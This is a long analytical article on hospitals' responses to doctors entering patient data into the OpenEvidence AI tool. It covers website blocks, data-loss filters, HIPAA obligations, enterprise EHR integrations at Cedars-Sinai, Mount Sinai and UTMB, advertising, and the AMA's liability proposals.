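The South Metropolitan Health Service, which runs public hospitals in Perth, Australia, issued an early ban in May 2023. Its chief executive, Paul Forden, emailed staff after learning that ChatGPT had been used to write medical notes. According to the broadcaster ABC, he told them to stop using such tools for any work involving patient information or other sensitive material, because the service could not be sure the information would stay confidential. The Guardian reported that the service later clarified that one doctor had used ChatGPT for one discharge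 summary, and that no confidential patient information had been breached. As at Monument Health, one doctor's conduct led to a restriction on everyone, but the Perth order was narrower in one respect, since it still let staff ask a chatbot general questions.

A warning page, like the one MaineHealth puts in front of OpenEvidence, also lets doctors keep asking general questions. Unlike a policy on the staff website, doctors see the warning when they might paste in patient information, but it still relies on them to comply.

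HIPAA requires covered entities to have and apply sanctions against individual workforce members who break their privacy policies. If Monument Health employed the physician and the entries broke its policies, it would have had to consider a sanction whether or not it blocked the tool. Many web filters can also apply different rules to different users, so a hospital can often block the website for one doctor and leave it open to the rest.

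OpenEvidence itself ended access in the UK and the European Union in April 2026, and hospitals there had no say in the decision. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* quotes an on-screen notice in which the company blamed "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and invited users to make their voices heard. The site's editor links the decision to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

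That law may well be part of the reason, but it doesn't apply in the UK, where Telecare Aware suggests guidance has been developing along similar lines. Medical-device law may be another reason, since in both places it can cover software meant to guide the treatment of individual patients. Neither explanation has much to do with Monument Health's problem. The quoted reason concerns the regulation of AI, and the withdrawal isn't evidence that OpenEvidence mishandled anyone's records.

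### How a hospital blocks a website

When a doctor types a web address, the computer first looks up the matching numerical address in a directory service. A hospital can set its own directory service to block lookups for a given site. It can also send all web traffic through a filter that checks each website against a list. Companies that sell these filters sort websites into categories, often including one for generative AI, so a hospital can block a single tool or the whole category. It can install software on the laptops and phones it manages to enforce the same rules outside the building. None of these controls apply to devices the hospital does not manage.

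Blocking the whole category of AI tools can cut off ones the hospital has approved, unless somebody keeps a list of exceptions. Blocking one website leaves its competitors available. Doximity and OpenAI also offer free tools to individual clinicians, and a doctor who has lost OpenEvidence could open an account with either in a few minutes. ICT&health's account of Monument Health's block names only OpenEvidence.

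The filter also logs each visit, typically recording the user or computer, the website, the time and the amount of data sent. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the log doesn't normally include the question the user typed. A hospital that wants to see the text can set its own computers to trust the filter, which then decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on. It can instead install software on each computer that checks text as someone pastes it into a browser.

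Data-loss prevention software looks for patterns in text, such as the nine digits of a Social Security number, or compares the text with a protected list of real patients' names and record numbers. When it finds a match, it can record the event, show a warning or stop the text from being sent.

The pasted admission note for the invented patient with rheumatoid arthritis and pneumonia contains her name, birth date, record number and admission date, and the software could recognise the note from any of them. It would normally let through a description of a 58-year-old woman who takes methotrexate, which contains none of those details. A website block stops both entries.

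Software that misses too many identifiers to make a note safe to share can still be good at blocking notes, because it only has to find one identifier to block a note. The weaker of the two programs that Palacios and colleagues tested on hospital notes caught about 76% of identifiers. If it had the same chance of catching each of the four identifiers in the pasted note, independently of the others, it would miss all four only about 0.3% of the time (0.24⁴). This estimate is optimistic, because a program that fails on one part of a strangely formatted note will probably fail on the rest too. If the doctor has removed everything except an admission date, the chance of missing it rises to 24%.

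Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital's doctors send an AI tool 1,000 questions a week. Thirty contain PHI, of which 20 are full notes and ten are questions with a single date left in. A block stops all 30, along with the 970 that contain no PHI. The filter stops nearly all of the 20 notes and seven or eight of the ten dated questions. With a 2% false-positive rate, it also stops about 19 of the harmless questions.

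On these assumptions, a filter can achieve most of what a block does with a small fraction of the disruption to doctors. But it is harder to run than a block, which a hospital can set up in an afternoon. Somebody has to tune the filter to the hospital's record numbers and review the alerts, and decrypting staff traffic raises privacy questions. The hospital also still needs an agreement with the vendor to cover any PHI the filter misses.

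### Information already sent

A block doesn't undo the entries that led to it. If Monument Health's physician entered protected health information, OpenEvidence still had it after the block unless somebody got the company to delete it. The block also doesn't change the duty to notify patients, because it doesn't reduce the risk to information already sent.

A block gives the hospital something to report in a breach letter and may count as the kind of prompt correction that lowers federal fines.

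A hasty block can hinder the investigation. If the hospital cuts off access and disciplines the physician before asking for a copy of the account's query history, it may have to rely on its own logs. The block doesn't close the account or cancel any terms the physician accepted. A careful hospital would ask the physician to preserve the history, get a copy, and then ask the company to delete its own copy.

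### How common unsanctioned use is

Unsanctioned use means staff use of an AI tool that their organisation has not approved. This includes tools the organisation has forbidden and the much larger number it has never considered. Surveys of how many doctors use AI do not measure unsanctioned use well, because they usually count approved tools too. The American Medical Association's figure of more than 80%, for example, would include a doctor whose hospital bought her a note-taking program.

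A large share of doctors' use of OpenEvidence in 2025 was probably unsanctioned. In a survey that year of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, 45% used the app, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT, according to a June New York Times article reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). Nearly all of that use must have taken place without an enterprise deal, since the company's first, with Mount Sinai, came only in March 2026. Some of those doctors own their practices and could approve the tool themselves, and some hospitals may have allowed it informally.

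Mount Sinai executives were surprised to learn, in a meeting with OpenEvidence, that about a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors were already using the company's tool, according to the same article. One of the executives, Dr. Gavin, called it an "aha" moment for the leadership.

Trainees were especially keen on OpenEvidence, according to STAT's May 2026 article *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. 'We're not crazy monsters'*. The company claims in the article to have about 650,000 active physician users in the US. That looks too high next to the JAMA study's 556,200, unless the study left out some accounts.

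Two other sources, both from companies with a commercial interest, measure unsanctioned use more directly. Wolters Kluwer Health, which publishes UpToDate and competes with OpenEvidence, surveyed health care workers and administrators for a report published in January 2026. More than 40% knew of colleagues who used unauthorised AI tools, and nearly 20% had used one themselves. The lower figure is more useful, because several people can know about the same colleague. It is probably an underestimate, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule and others don't know which tools their employer has approved.

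Netskope, a security company that filters web traffic, can observe directly how people use AI. It reported in 2025 that 71% of the health care workers who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, down from 87% a year earlier. It linked the fall to employers providing approved tools. Its customers have all bought security software, so they may not be typical, and using a personal account doesn't prove that anyone entered PHI.

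Given these figures, the physician at Monument Health was probably not the only one there using OpenEvidence without a hospital agreement. The figures don't show how many of the others entered anything that could identify a patient.

### The case for blocking

ICT&health doesn't give Woodard's reasons for the block, but a hospital in Monument Health's position could defend one like this:

1. Staff are sending patient information to a company in a way that is unlawful, or that the hospital has not assessed.
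2. Training and warnings will not stop them.
3. A block will substantially reduce these disclosures.
4. The reduction is worth more than what doctors and patients lose.

If the hospital has no business associate agreement with the company and an employed doctor enters protected health information (PHI), the disclosure is probably unlawful. That is a reason to stop entries that contain PHI, which may be a small minority. A broader reason, and one that is easier to defend, is that the hospital has not assessed the disclosures. HIPAA requires a hospital to analyse the risks to its electronic PHI, and it can't have done that for a tool it has only just discovered is in use. This justifies blocking the tool for as long as the assessment takes, but not leaving the block in place for years.

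There is little evidence that training and warnings fail. The assistant at the Dutch medical practice entered patients' data into a chatbot against the practice's rules, so a rule isn't always enough, but we can infer little from one failure about how many other people the rule restrained. MaineHealth evidently thought a warning was worth trying, though its notice includes no figures on whether fewer staff entered PHI afterwards.

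Whether a warning works probably depends on why doctors enter PHI. One clear sentence could correct an honest mistake by a doctor who read "HIPAA Compliant" under the search box and believed it. A doctor who knows the rule but has patients waiting may paste in the note anyway. Monument Health presumably knows which case was closer to its physician's. If it had never told its doctors what they could enter, it had little way of knowing that telling them would fail.

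Woodard told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians who were not "at least exploring how to use these tools today" should be asking how to start. He said he used language models as a "thought partner" to strengthen presentations and expand ideas. His encouragement was general and did not mention OpenEvidence or entering patient records, but a physician at Monument Health could reasonably have taken it as a sign that trying a popular medical AI tool was welcome. That makes clear instructions about PHI more important.

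A block almost certainly reduces disclosures to the blocked tool because it removes the easiest way to make them, which is to copy a note from the electronic health record (EHR) and paste it into the tool on the same computer. The effect on total disclosures to AI tools is less certain because some doctors will switch to a competitor. If 30 entries a week contained PHI and a third of them moved to another tool with no agreement, the block would prevent 20 a week.

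At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after ChatGPT became unavailable. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing censorship rose over the same period.

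The quick recovery could mean that the programmers found substitutes, regained access or adjusted. It suggests that both the benefits and the drawbacks of a block may shrink within days. Doctors may respond differently, however, and an employee who gets around an employer's block risks losing their job, a risk that Italian programmers who got around the shutdown generally didn't face. A hospital could compare how much PHI its filters detect being sent to any AI website in the month before the block and the month after. Visits to the blocked website alone would be a poor measure, because they would fall after almost any block.

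### The physicians' case

The objectors at Monument Health probably argued that OpenEvidence helps them care for patients, that most questions don't require protected health information (PHI), and that a block leads people to use AI where the organization can't see it.

Doctors find the tool useful. They asked it 30 million questions in May 2026, nearly twice as many as six months earlier, according to company figures in an article the Connecticut Hospital Association reprinted. Heavy use is weaker evidence that the tool helps patients, and none of the published comparisons of its accuracy measured whether anyone's health improved. In a survey Vaidya covered in November, many physicians used AI to review literature and make clinical decisions but worried about its accuracy and its effect on newer employees.

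How much a block hinders doctors also depends on which other tools they have. Monument Health's clinicians kept the AI features in their EHR. In an April announcement, Monument Health described features that summarise a patient's chart before an appointment, pick out findings such as lung nodules from radiology reports, and draft hospital summaries and messages in plain language. Burton Hayes, an internist who helps run its clinical software, added that AI could suggest diagnoses based on a visit. None of these features answers questions by searching the medical literature, as OpenEvidence does. But the announcement gave only examples, and Monument Health may well subscribe to a conventional reference work. Doctors there could still look up a dose of apixaban, but perhaps not in the few seconds they have between patients.

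Doctors probably lose the most from the block when they have questions outside their field. In a large city hospital, a family physician may be able to ask a specialist down the corridor about a rare drug reaction. In a small hospital in western South Dakota, the nearest specialist could be hours away by road, and a phone call takes up two people's time. A fast reference tool is therefore more useful to Monument Health than to many of the health systems that have adopted it.

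The physicians have good reason to say that most questions don't need PHI. About half of OpenEvidence queries don't concern a specific patient's care, and doctors can ask most of the others with an age, a diagnosis and a few test results. But the hospital is objecting to what a doctor did enter, and doctors may still enter PHI when they don't need to. The physicians' point is strongest as an argument for a narrower measure. If doctors can do without PHI, they lose very little from a warning page or a filter that stops only PHI, and a hospital that chooses a full block should be able to explain why neither was enough.

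A block can push use out of sight only if the hospital could see that use before. At Mount Sinai, which had no block, roughly 3,000 doctors were using OpenEvidence without the leadership's knowledge. Monument Health didn't know about its physician's entries at first either. But a hospital can still lose some information by blocking a website. While the site is open, the web filter logs who visits it and how often, which can help the hospital decide whom to train or whether to negotiate a contract. Once the site is blocked, the filter logs only failed attempts, and those will tend to dwindle as people stop trying.

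A block may also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Suppose a second doctor at Monument Health realises that she has also pasted in a few notes. She has just seen everyone lose access to the tool because of a colleague's entries. If she keeps quiet, the hospital can't assess the risk to those patients or ask the company to delete their information. There is no direct evidence that this happened at Monument Health, but it is a predictable effect of restricting everyone because of one person's error. A hospital could reduce this effect by promising not to punish anyone who reports past entries by a certain date, if its sanctions policy allows that.

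A short block is much easier to defend than a permanent one. In the first weeks after finding entries from more than 100 records, a hospital doesn't know how many other doctors have done the same, and each day of open access could increase the number of patients affected. Once it has reviewed its logs and told staff what they may enter, the privacy benefit shrinks, but doctors still go without the tool. The company's terms for hospitals can also change during the block, as they did in December. Monument Health could now keep the block until it has read OpenEvidence's institutional BAA, but would need a new reason to continue it if the terms were acceptable.

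## Hospital-wide agreements and tools built into the patient record

A hospital that wants its doctors to use OpenEvidence with real patient details can sign a contract with the company and let them open the tool from inside its electronic health record (EHR). Several large health systems introduced versions of this in 2026. Such a contract would probably have made most of the Monument Health physician's entries lawful. But connecting the tool to the record can give the company far more patient information than doctors type in.

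### The parts of approved access

Hospitals usually announce a "collaboration" or "deployment", words that can cover very different arrangements. Full approved access has four parts:

- an institutional agreement, meaning a business associate agreement (BAA) that the hospital itself has signed
- hospital logins, so that staff enter the tool with their work credentials
- a link to the EHR
- audit records that show who asked what, and which patient information the tool used

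A shallow EHR link is a button in the EHR that opens OpenEvidence, which receives only what the clinician types. A deep link also adds details from the patient's chart to the question.

A hospital can have some of these parts without the others. It could sign a BAA and leave staff on the ordinary website. The BAA would cover what staff paste in, without giving the company access to patient charts. The hospital could also add hospital logins to a tool with no BAA. It would then know who was using the tool, but HIPAA still wouldn't permit staff to enter protected health information (PHI).

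Sutter Health, a Californian system, seems to have started with a limited link between OpenEvidence and Epic, its patient record system. HLTH's *Sutter Health Collaborates with OpenEvidence to Integrate AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes physicians searching guidelines and studies from within Epic and does not mention patient details passing to the company.

Audit records are probably the easiest part to neglect. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) describes hospital departments that connect AI tools to the EHR through a shared account because that is the quickest way to get them running. The logs then show that the account read a chart, but not who was using it. In a survey by Balonis's employer, the security company Kiteworks, half of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals said they could not produce a complete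 record of AI data access within one business day. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in that finding, but the problem is plausible.

Abridge's *context aware clinical intelligence extended to all partners*, which promotes a rival tool, says a secure link to the record is possible because the organisation provides the access instead of the individual claiming it. A doctor acting alone can't open the hospital's EHR to outside software, but a link built by a hospital can be insecure too. Abridge also complains that when clinicians adopt tools one by one, they send patient information with their questions. A tool linked to the record still receives patient information, usually more of it, but under a contract.

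### A record-linked question at Cedars-Sinai

The clearest public example of deep integration with the EHR is at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system that treats about a million patients a year. On 20 May, it announced that its physicians, nurses, pharmacists and therapists could use OpenEvidence together with information from the EHR (Cedars-Sinai, 2026).

On the ordinary website, a doctor asking about the invented 58-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis and pneumonia has to type in her age, diagnoses, methotrexate dose and creatinine. With a deep link, the doctor could open OpenEvidence from her chart and type only "Should she stop the methotrexate?" The software would take the other details from the chart, look for literature that fits them and write an answer with citations.

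Cedars-Sinai lists previous procedures, other illnesses, medications, allergies and "other health data recorded over time" among the details the tool can use. *Cedars-Sinai Deploys OpenEvidence Enterprise Platform to Drive Precision Clinical Decision Support* (Pennic, 2026) adds laboratory data. Neither account specifies whether the patient's name, birth date or record number is also shared with the tool. The software shouldn't need them to answer a clinical question. But even one dated test result would fail HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard for de-identification, so Cedars-Sinai almost certainly needs a business associate agreement (BAA) even if it withholds names.

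Cedars-Sinai promises that OpenEvidence will not store patient information from the EHR, and that the information will be used only to support decisions about individual patients' care. Pennic's weaker summary is that OpenEvidence never "permanently" stores the information or trains its underlying models on it. A company could keep data for 30 days and still fit that description. The same article also states without qualification that OpenEvidence does not store or retain patient records, so "permanently" may be loose wording, but one would have to check the contract to be sure.

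The hospital's promise also covers only information from the EHR. It doesn't mention what clinicians type or what the answers repeat. An answer might state that the patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate and has a creatinine of 1.6. If OpenEvidence saves the conversation so the doctor can return to it, the company has stored those details.

Storing nothing has a drawback, however. If the patient came to harm, an investigator would want to know which details the software had used, so somebody would need to have kept a copy. The natural place to keep it is the hospital's own system. Cedars-Sinai has a committee of data scientists, clinicians and administrators that reviews AI tools before they go live and audits their impact, but its announcement doesn't describe the logs it keeps.

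Six months after the launch, over 60% of OpenEvidence queries at Cedars-Sinai used context from the EHR, according to company figures Pennic relayed in December. The percentage was reported without the total number of queries, and it isn't clear whether clinicians chose to add the context or the software added it by default. For comparison, about 52% of the queries in the JAMA study concerned clinical decisions. Clinicians may ask more about particular patients when the tool is in the chart, or the software may attach patient details to some questions that don't need them.

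### Access at Mount Sinai and UTMB

Mount Sinai opened OpenEvidence to registered nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians, according to *Mount Sinai Integrates OpenEvidence AI Platform into Epic EHR* (Pennic, 2026). The tool runs inside Epic, though the article doesn't include how staff log in. At first, the tool probably had only a limited link to patient data. In May, Nicholas Gavin, who leads clinical innovation at Mount Sinai, called real-time integration of that data an "eventual goal" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature, expands hospital footprint with Cedars-Sinai tie-up*.

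The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) is clearer about logins. Physicians and other clinical users at its hospitals on four campuses and more than 100 clinics log in with their standard work credentials. Its announcement doesn't mention a BAA or any patient details that pass from the record.

| Health system | Announced in 2026 | Who gets access | Login | Patient details from the EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
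| Sutter Health | February | Physicians | Not described | None mentioned |
| Mount Sinai | March | Physicians, registered nurses, pharmacists | Not described | An "eventual goal" in May |
| Cedars-Sinai | May | Physicians, nurses, pharmacists, therapists | Not described | Yes |
| UTMB | September, after a March launch | Physicians and other clinical users | Standard work credentials | None mentioned |

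Sutter's announcement came almost seven weeks before Mount Sinai's, but OpenEvidence called the Mount Sinai deal its first enterprise deal with a health system. The company may have meant the first deal to cover the whole care team.

Hospital logins matter when somebody leaves. The Ontario hospital whose meeting Otter.ai recorded had left a former physician's personal email address on the invitation for more than a year. UTMB can presumably end a departing doctor's access by disabling one work account. A personal OpenEvidence account would still work after the doctor left, because it is tied to the doctor's NPI, not the job.

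About a third of Mount Sinai's doctors were using OpenEvidence before the hospital had a deal. They are a counterexample to Pennic's argument that pharmacists won't use a tool if they have to open a new browser tab and log in to a separate system. Convenience probably still helps. More than half of UTMB's clinicians now actively use the tool, and UTMB reports strong growth since the launch, but it gives no figure for use before then.

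### OpenEvidence Enterprise

On 3 December 2026 OpenEvidence extended the offer to every US health system and practice. According to Pennic, the company charges no licence or integration fee for OpenEvidence Enterprise, provides an institutional BAA and helps with the launch. The product works with any EHR that has passed the federal government's certification tests. Epic's software is certified, so compatibility should not be an obstacle for Monument Health. Hughes, who covered the launch for the trade publication Healthcare Dive, suggests that free deployment could set OpenEvidence apart in a highly competitive market.

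Even when a hospital pays no fee, its lawyers have to read the BAA, its security staff have to assess the connection, and somebody has to decide which parts of the chart the software may read. A big academic centre employs people for all of this, while a small rural hospital may have one person who handles it alongside other duties.

OpenEvidence counts more than 500 health systems and provider groups as partners, though Pennic's account doesn't explain what a partnership involves. Most of the 13 institutions it lists as having helped design the product are large academic centres or health systems. It also quotes Michael Roebuck, who has worked for almost 30 years at Hurley Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Flint, Michigan. He said OpenEvidence exceeded expectations by more than any other tool.

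Neither Monument Health nor MaineHealth is on that list, and Pennic does not mention a response from either. It is unclear whether they are considering the offer. Even if they are, a proper review of the contract would take longer than the few days since the launch.

### What a contract would have changed at Monument Health

If Monument Health had signed an institutional agreement and connected OpenEvidence to its EHR before the physician began using it, the physician would have had little reason to copy notes into a browser. Any PHI that reached the company would have been sent under a contract that Monument Health had accepted, so there would probably have been no breach to assess. With good audit records, the hospital could also have looked up which charts the physician's questions drew on and what data was sent outside the hospital.

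Signing a BAA now would do much less about the entries Monument Health has already found. A BAA normally covers disclosures only from the date it takes effect, so one signed in December wouldn't make an unlawful entry from the summer lawful. It also wouldn't close doctors' existing personal accounts. A doctor who kept using one on a phone at home might still be outside the agreement, unless it covered personal accounts.

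A deep link would also send more patient information to the company. In the earlier invented example, a hospital's doctors asked 1,000 questions a week, and 30 of them contained PHI. If the hospital connected its EHR and 60% of questions used the record, as at Cedars-Sinai, 600 a week would include details from patients' charts, 20 times as many. Whether all 600 counted as PHI would depend on what the link passed on.

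This is generally lawful under a BAA, but HIPAA's minimum necessary rule still applies, so the link shouldn't send a whole chart to answer a question about a dose. OpenEvidence describes its EHR integration as configurable, so a hospital may be able to limit what it sends. In a May article, Pennic claims that the connection at Cedars-Sinai doesn't increase the hospital's exposure to cyberattack. That is hard to accept, because an intruder inside the vendor's systems could intercept information passing through them even if the vendor stored none of it.

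A contract doesn't make the answers more accurate either. Researchers at NYU Langone, one of the 13 institutions on OpenEvidence's list, ran the comparison in which general-purpose models beat the tool. People at a large hospital can disagree, but this example shows that a hospital's partnership with a vendor is poor evidence that the vendor's tool is the most accurate available.

Both that comparison and the later one by Feng and colleagues tested written questions, not questions that software had filled out from a live chart. A deep link could prevent some errors, for example by supplying an allergy the doctor forgot to mention, but it could also cause new ones. If an 82-year-old of average weight had a creatinine of 1.3 in the spring and 1.7 today, today's value would call for the reduced dose of apixaban. If the software used the spring result, it would recommend the full dose, with a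 correct citation. A doctor who had typed in the number would at least know which result the answer relied on.

A trial in a few clinics might catch errors like this before every clinician depends on the tool. Sutter, Mount Sinai and Cedars-Sinai introduced OpenEvidence across their whole organisations without one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Gavin said that Mount Sinai runs pilots when necessary and that OpenEvidence did not need one. Shaun Miller, the chief health informatics officer at Cedars-Sinai, argued that a full launch gave staff equal access and produced broad feedback early. Both hospitals planned to evaluate the tool as staff used it.

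### Who pays when the hospital doesn't

In May, all three systems were using OpenEvidence's advertising-supported version. Miller defended it by pointing out that clinicians have long read research in journals that carry advertisements. The comparison works for the ordinary website but is weaker for a tool inside the EHR, because a printed journal has no access to patients' charts.

The promise at Cedars-Sinai to use EHR information only for patient care would, if taken literally, stop OpenEvidence from choosing advertisements based on a patient's chart. But the company accepts "contextual advertising", which could include advertisements matched to the software's answers. If the software reads in the chart that a patient takes methotrexate and its answer discusses alternatives, an advertisement matched to that answer depends indirectly on the chart, even if no one at the company or the advertiser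 sees the patient's details. A hospital that objects to this would be wise to have the contract forbid it explicitly.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder and chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare in May that the company was developing an ad-free version for large health systems that wanted one, with room for substantial customisation. Pennic's account does not make clear whether the free Enterprise product carries advertisements. Since there is no licence or integration fee, advertising is the most likely source of revenue, though the company may also hope to sell customised versions later.

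Free installation might make business sense. Paragi's valuation estimate implies yearly revenue of about $100 million, and by May the company was handling over a million questions a day, which works out roughly to at most 27 cents a question. At that rate, a health system whose staff asked 1,000 questions a day would bring the company almost $100,000 a year, if advertisers paid as much for questions asked inside an EHR. Installation also makes it harder for a competitor to win the hospital later.

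### Who answers for a harmful recommendation

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published an issue brief on who should be responsible when clinical AI harms a patient. The AMA calls for clear accountability and divides it among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools.

According to Balonis's account of the brief, physicians should answer for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise, and health systems for how they select, implement, govern and monitor AI. The brief adds that a physician's oversight cannot make up for inadequate evidence or poor system design. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is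 outside their control.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make the customer cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues. OpenEvidence's terms for individual users include such a clause, and a hospital negotiating an institutional contract should check for a similar one.

Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that these would protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harm from specific tools they require physicians to use. One example the AMA gives is a plausible recommendation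 based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to check. The apixaban error above would fit this example unless the tool displayed the result it had used.

Existing law may be less favourable to doctors. In an Alabama wrongful death case described by Bettelheim, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. OpenEvidence similarly states in its terms that it does not give medical advice. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving towards holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

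The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would move risk away from them. A patient could go uncompensated if the law shielded the doctor and the vendor's contract shielded the vendor. The AMA presumably means its insurance requirement to prevent this, but that helps only if the law also lets patients claim against the vendor. Balonis notes that the October brief is a policy position, not a statute, and argues that health systems will bear the burden in practice because they control access to patient data.

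Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in a system when they can't see how it works. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, so a new FDA framework would not cover every clinical AI tool.

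The brief is about injuries to patients, not privacy, so it wouldn't decide who was responsible for the entries at Monument Health, but it could affect what the hospital does next. Under the AMA's approach, Monument Health would be responsible for selecting and monitoring OpenEvidence if it adopted the tool. A hospital that keeps the tool blocked takes on much less of that responsibility, even if its doctors keep using it on their phones.
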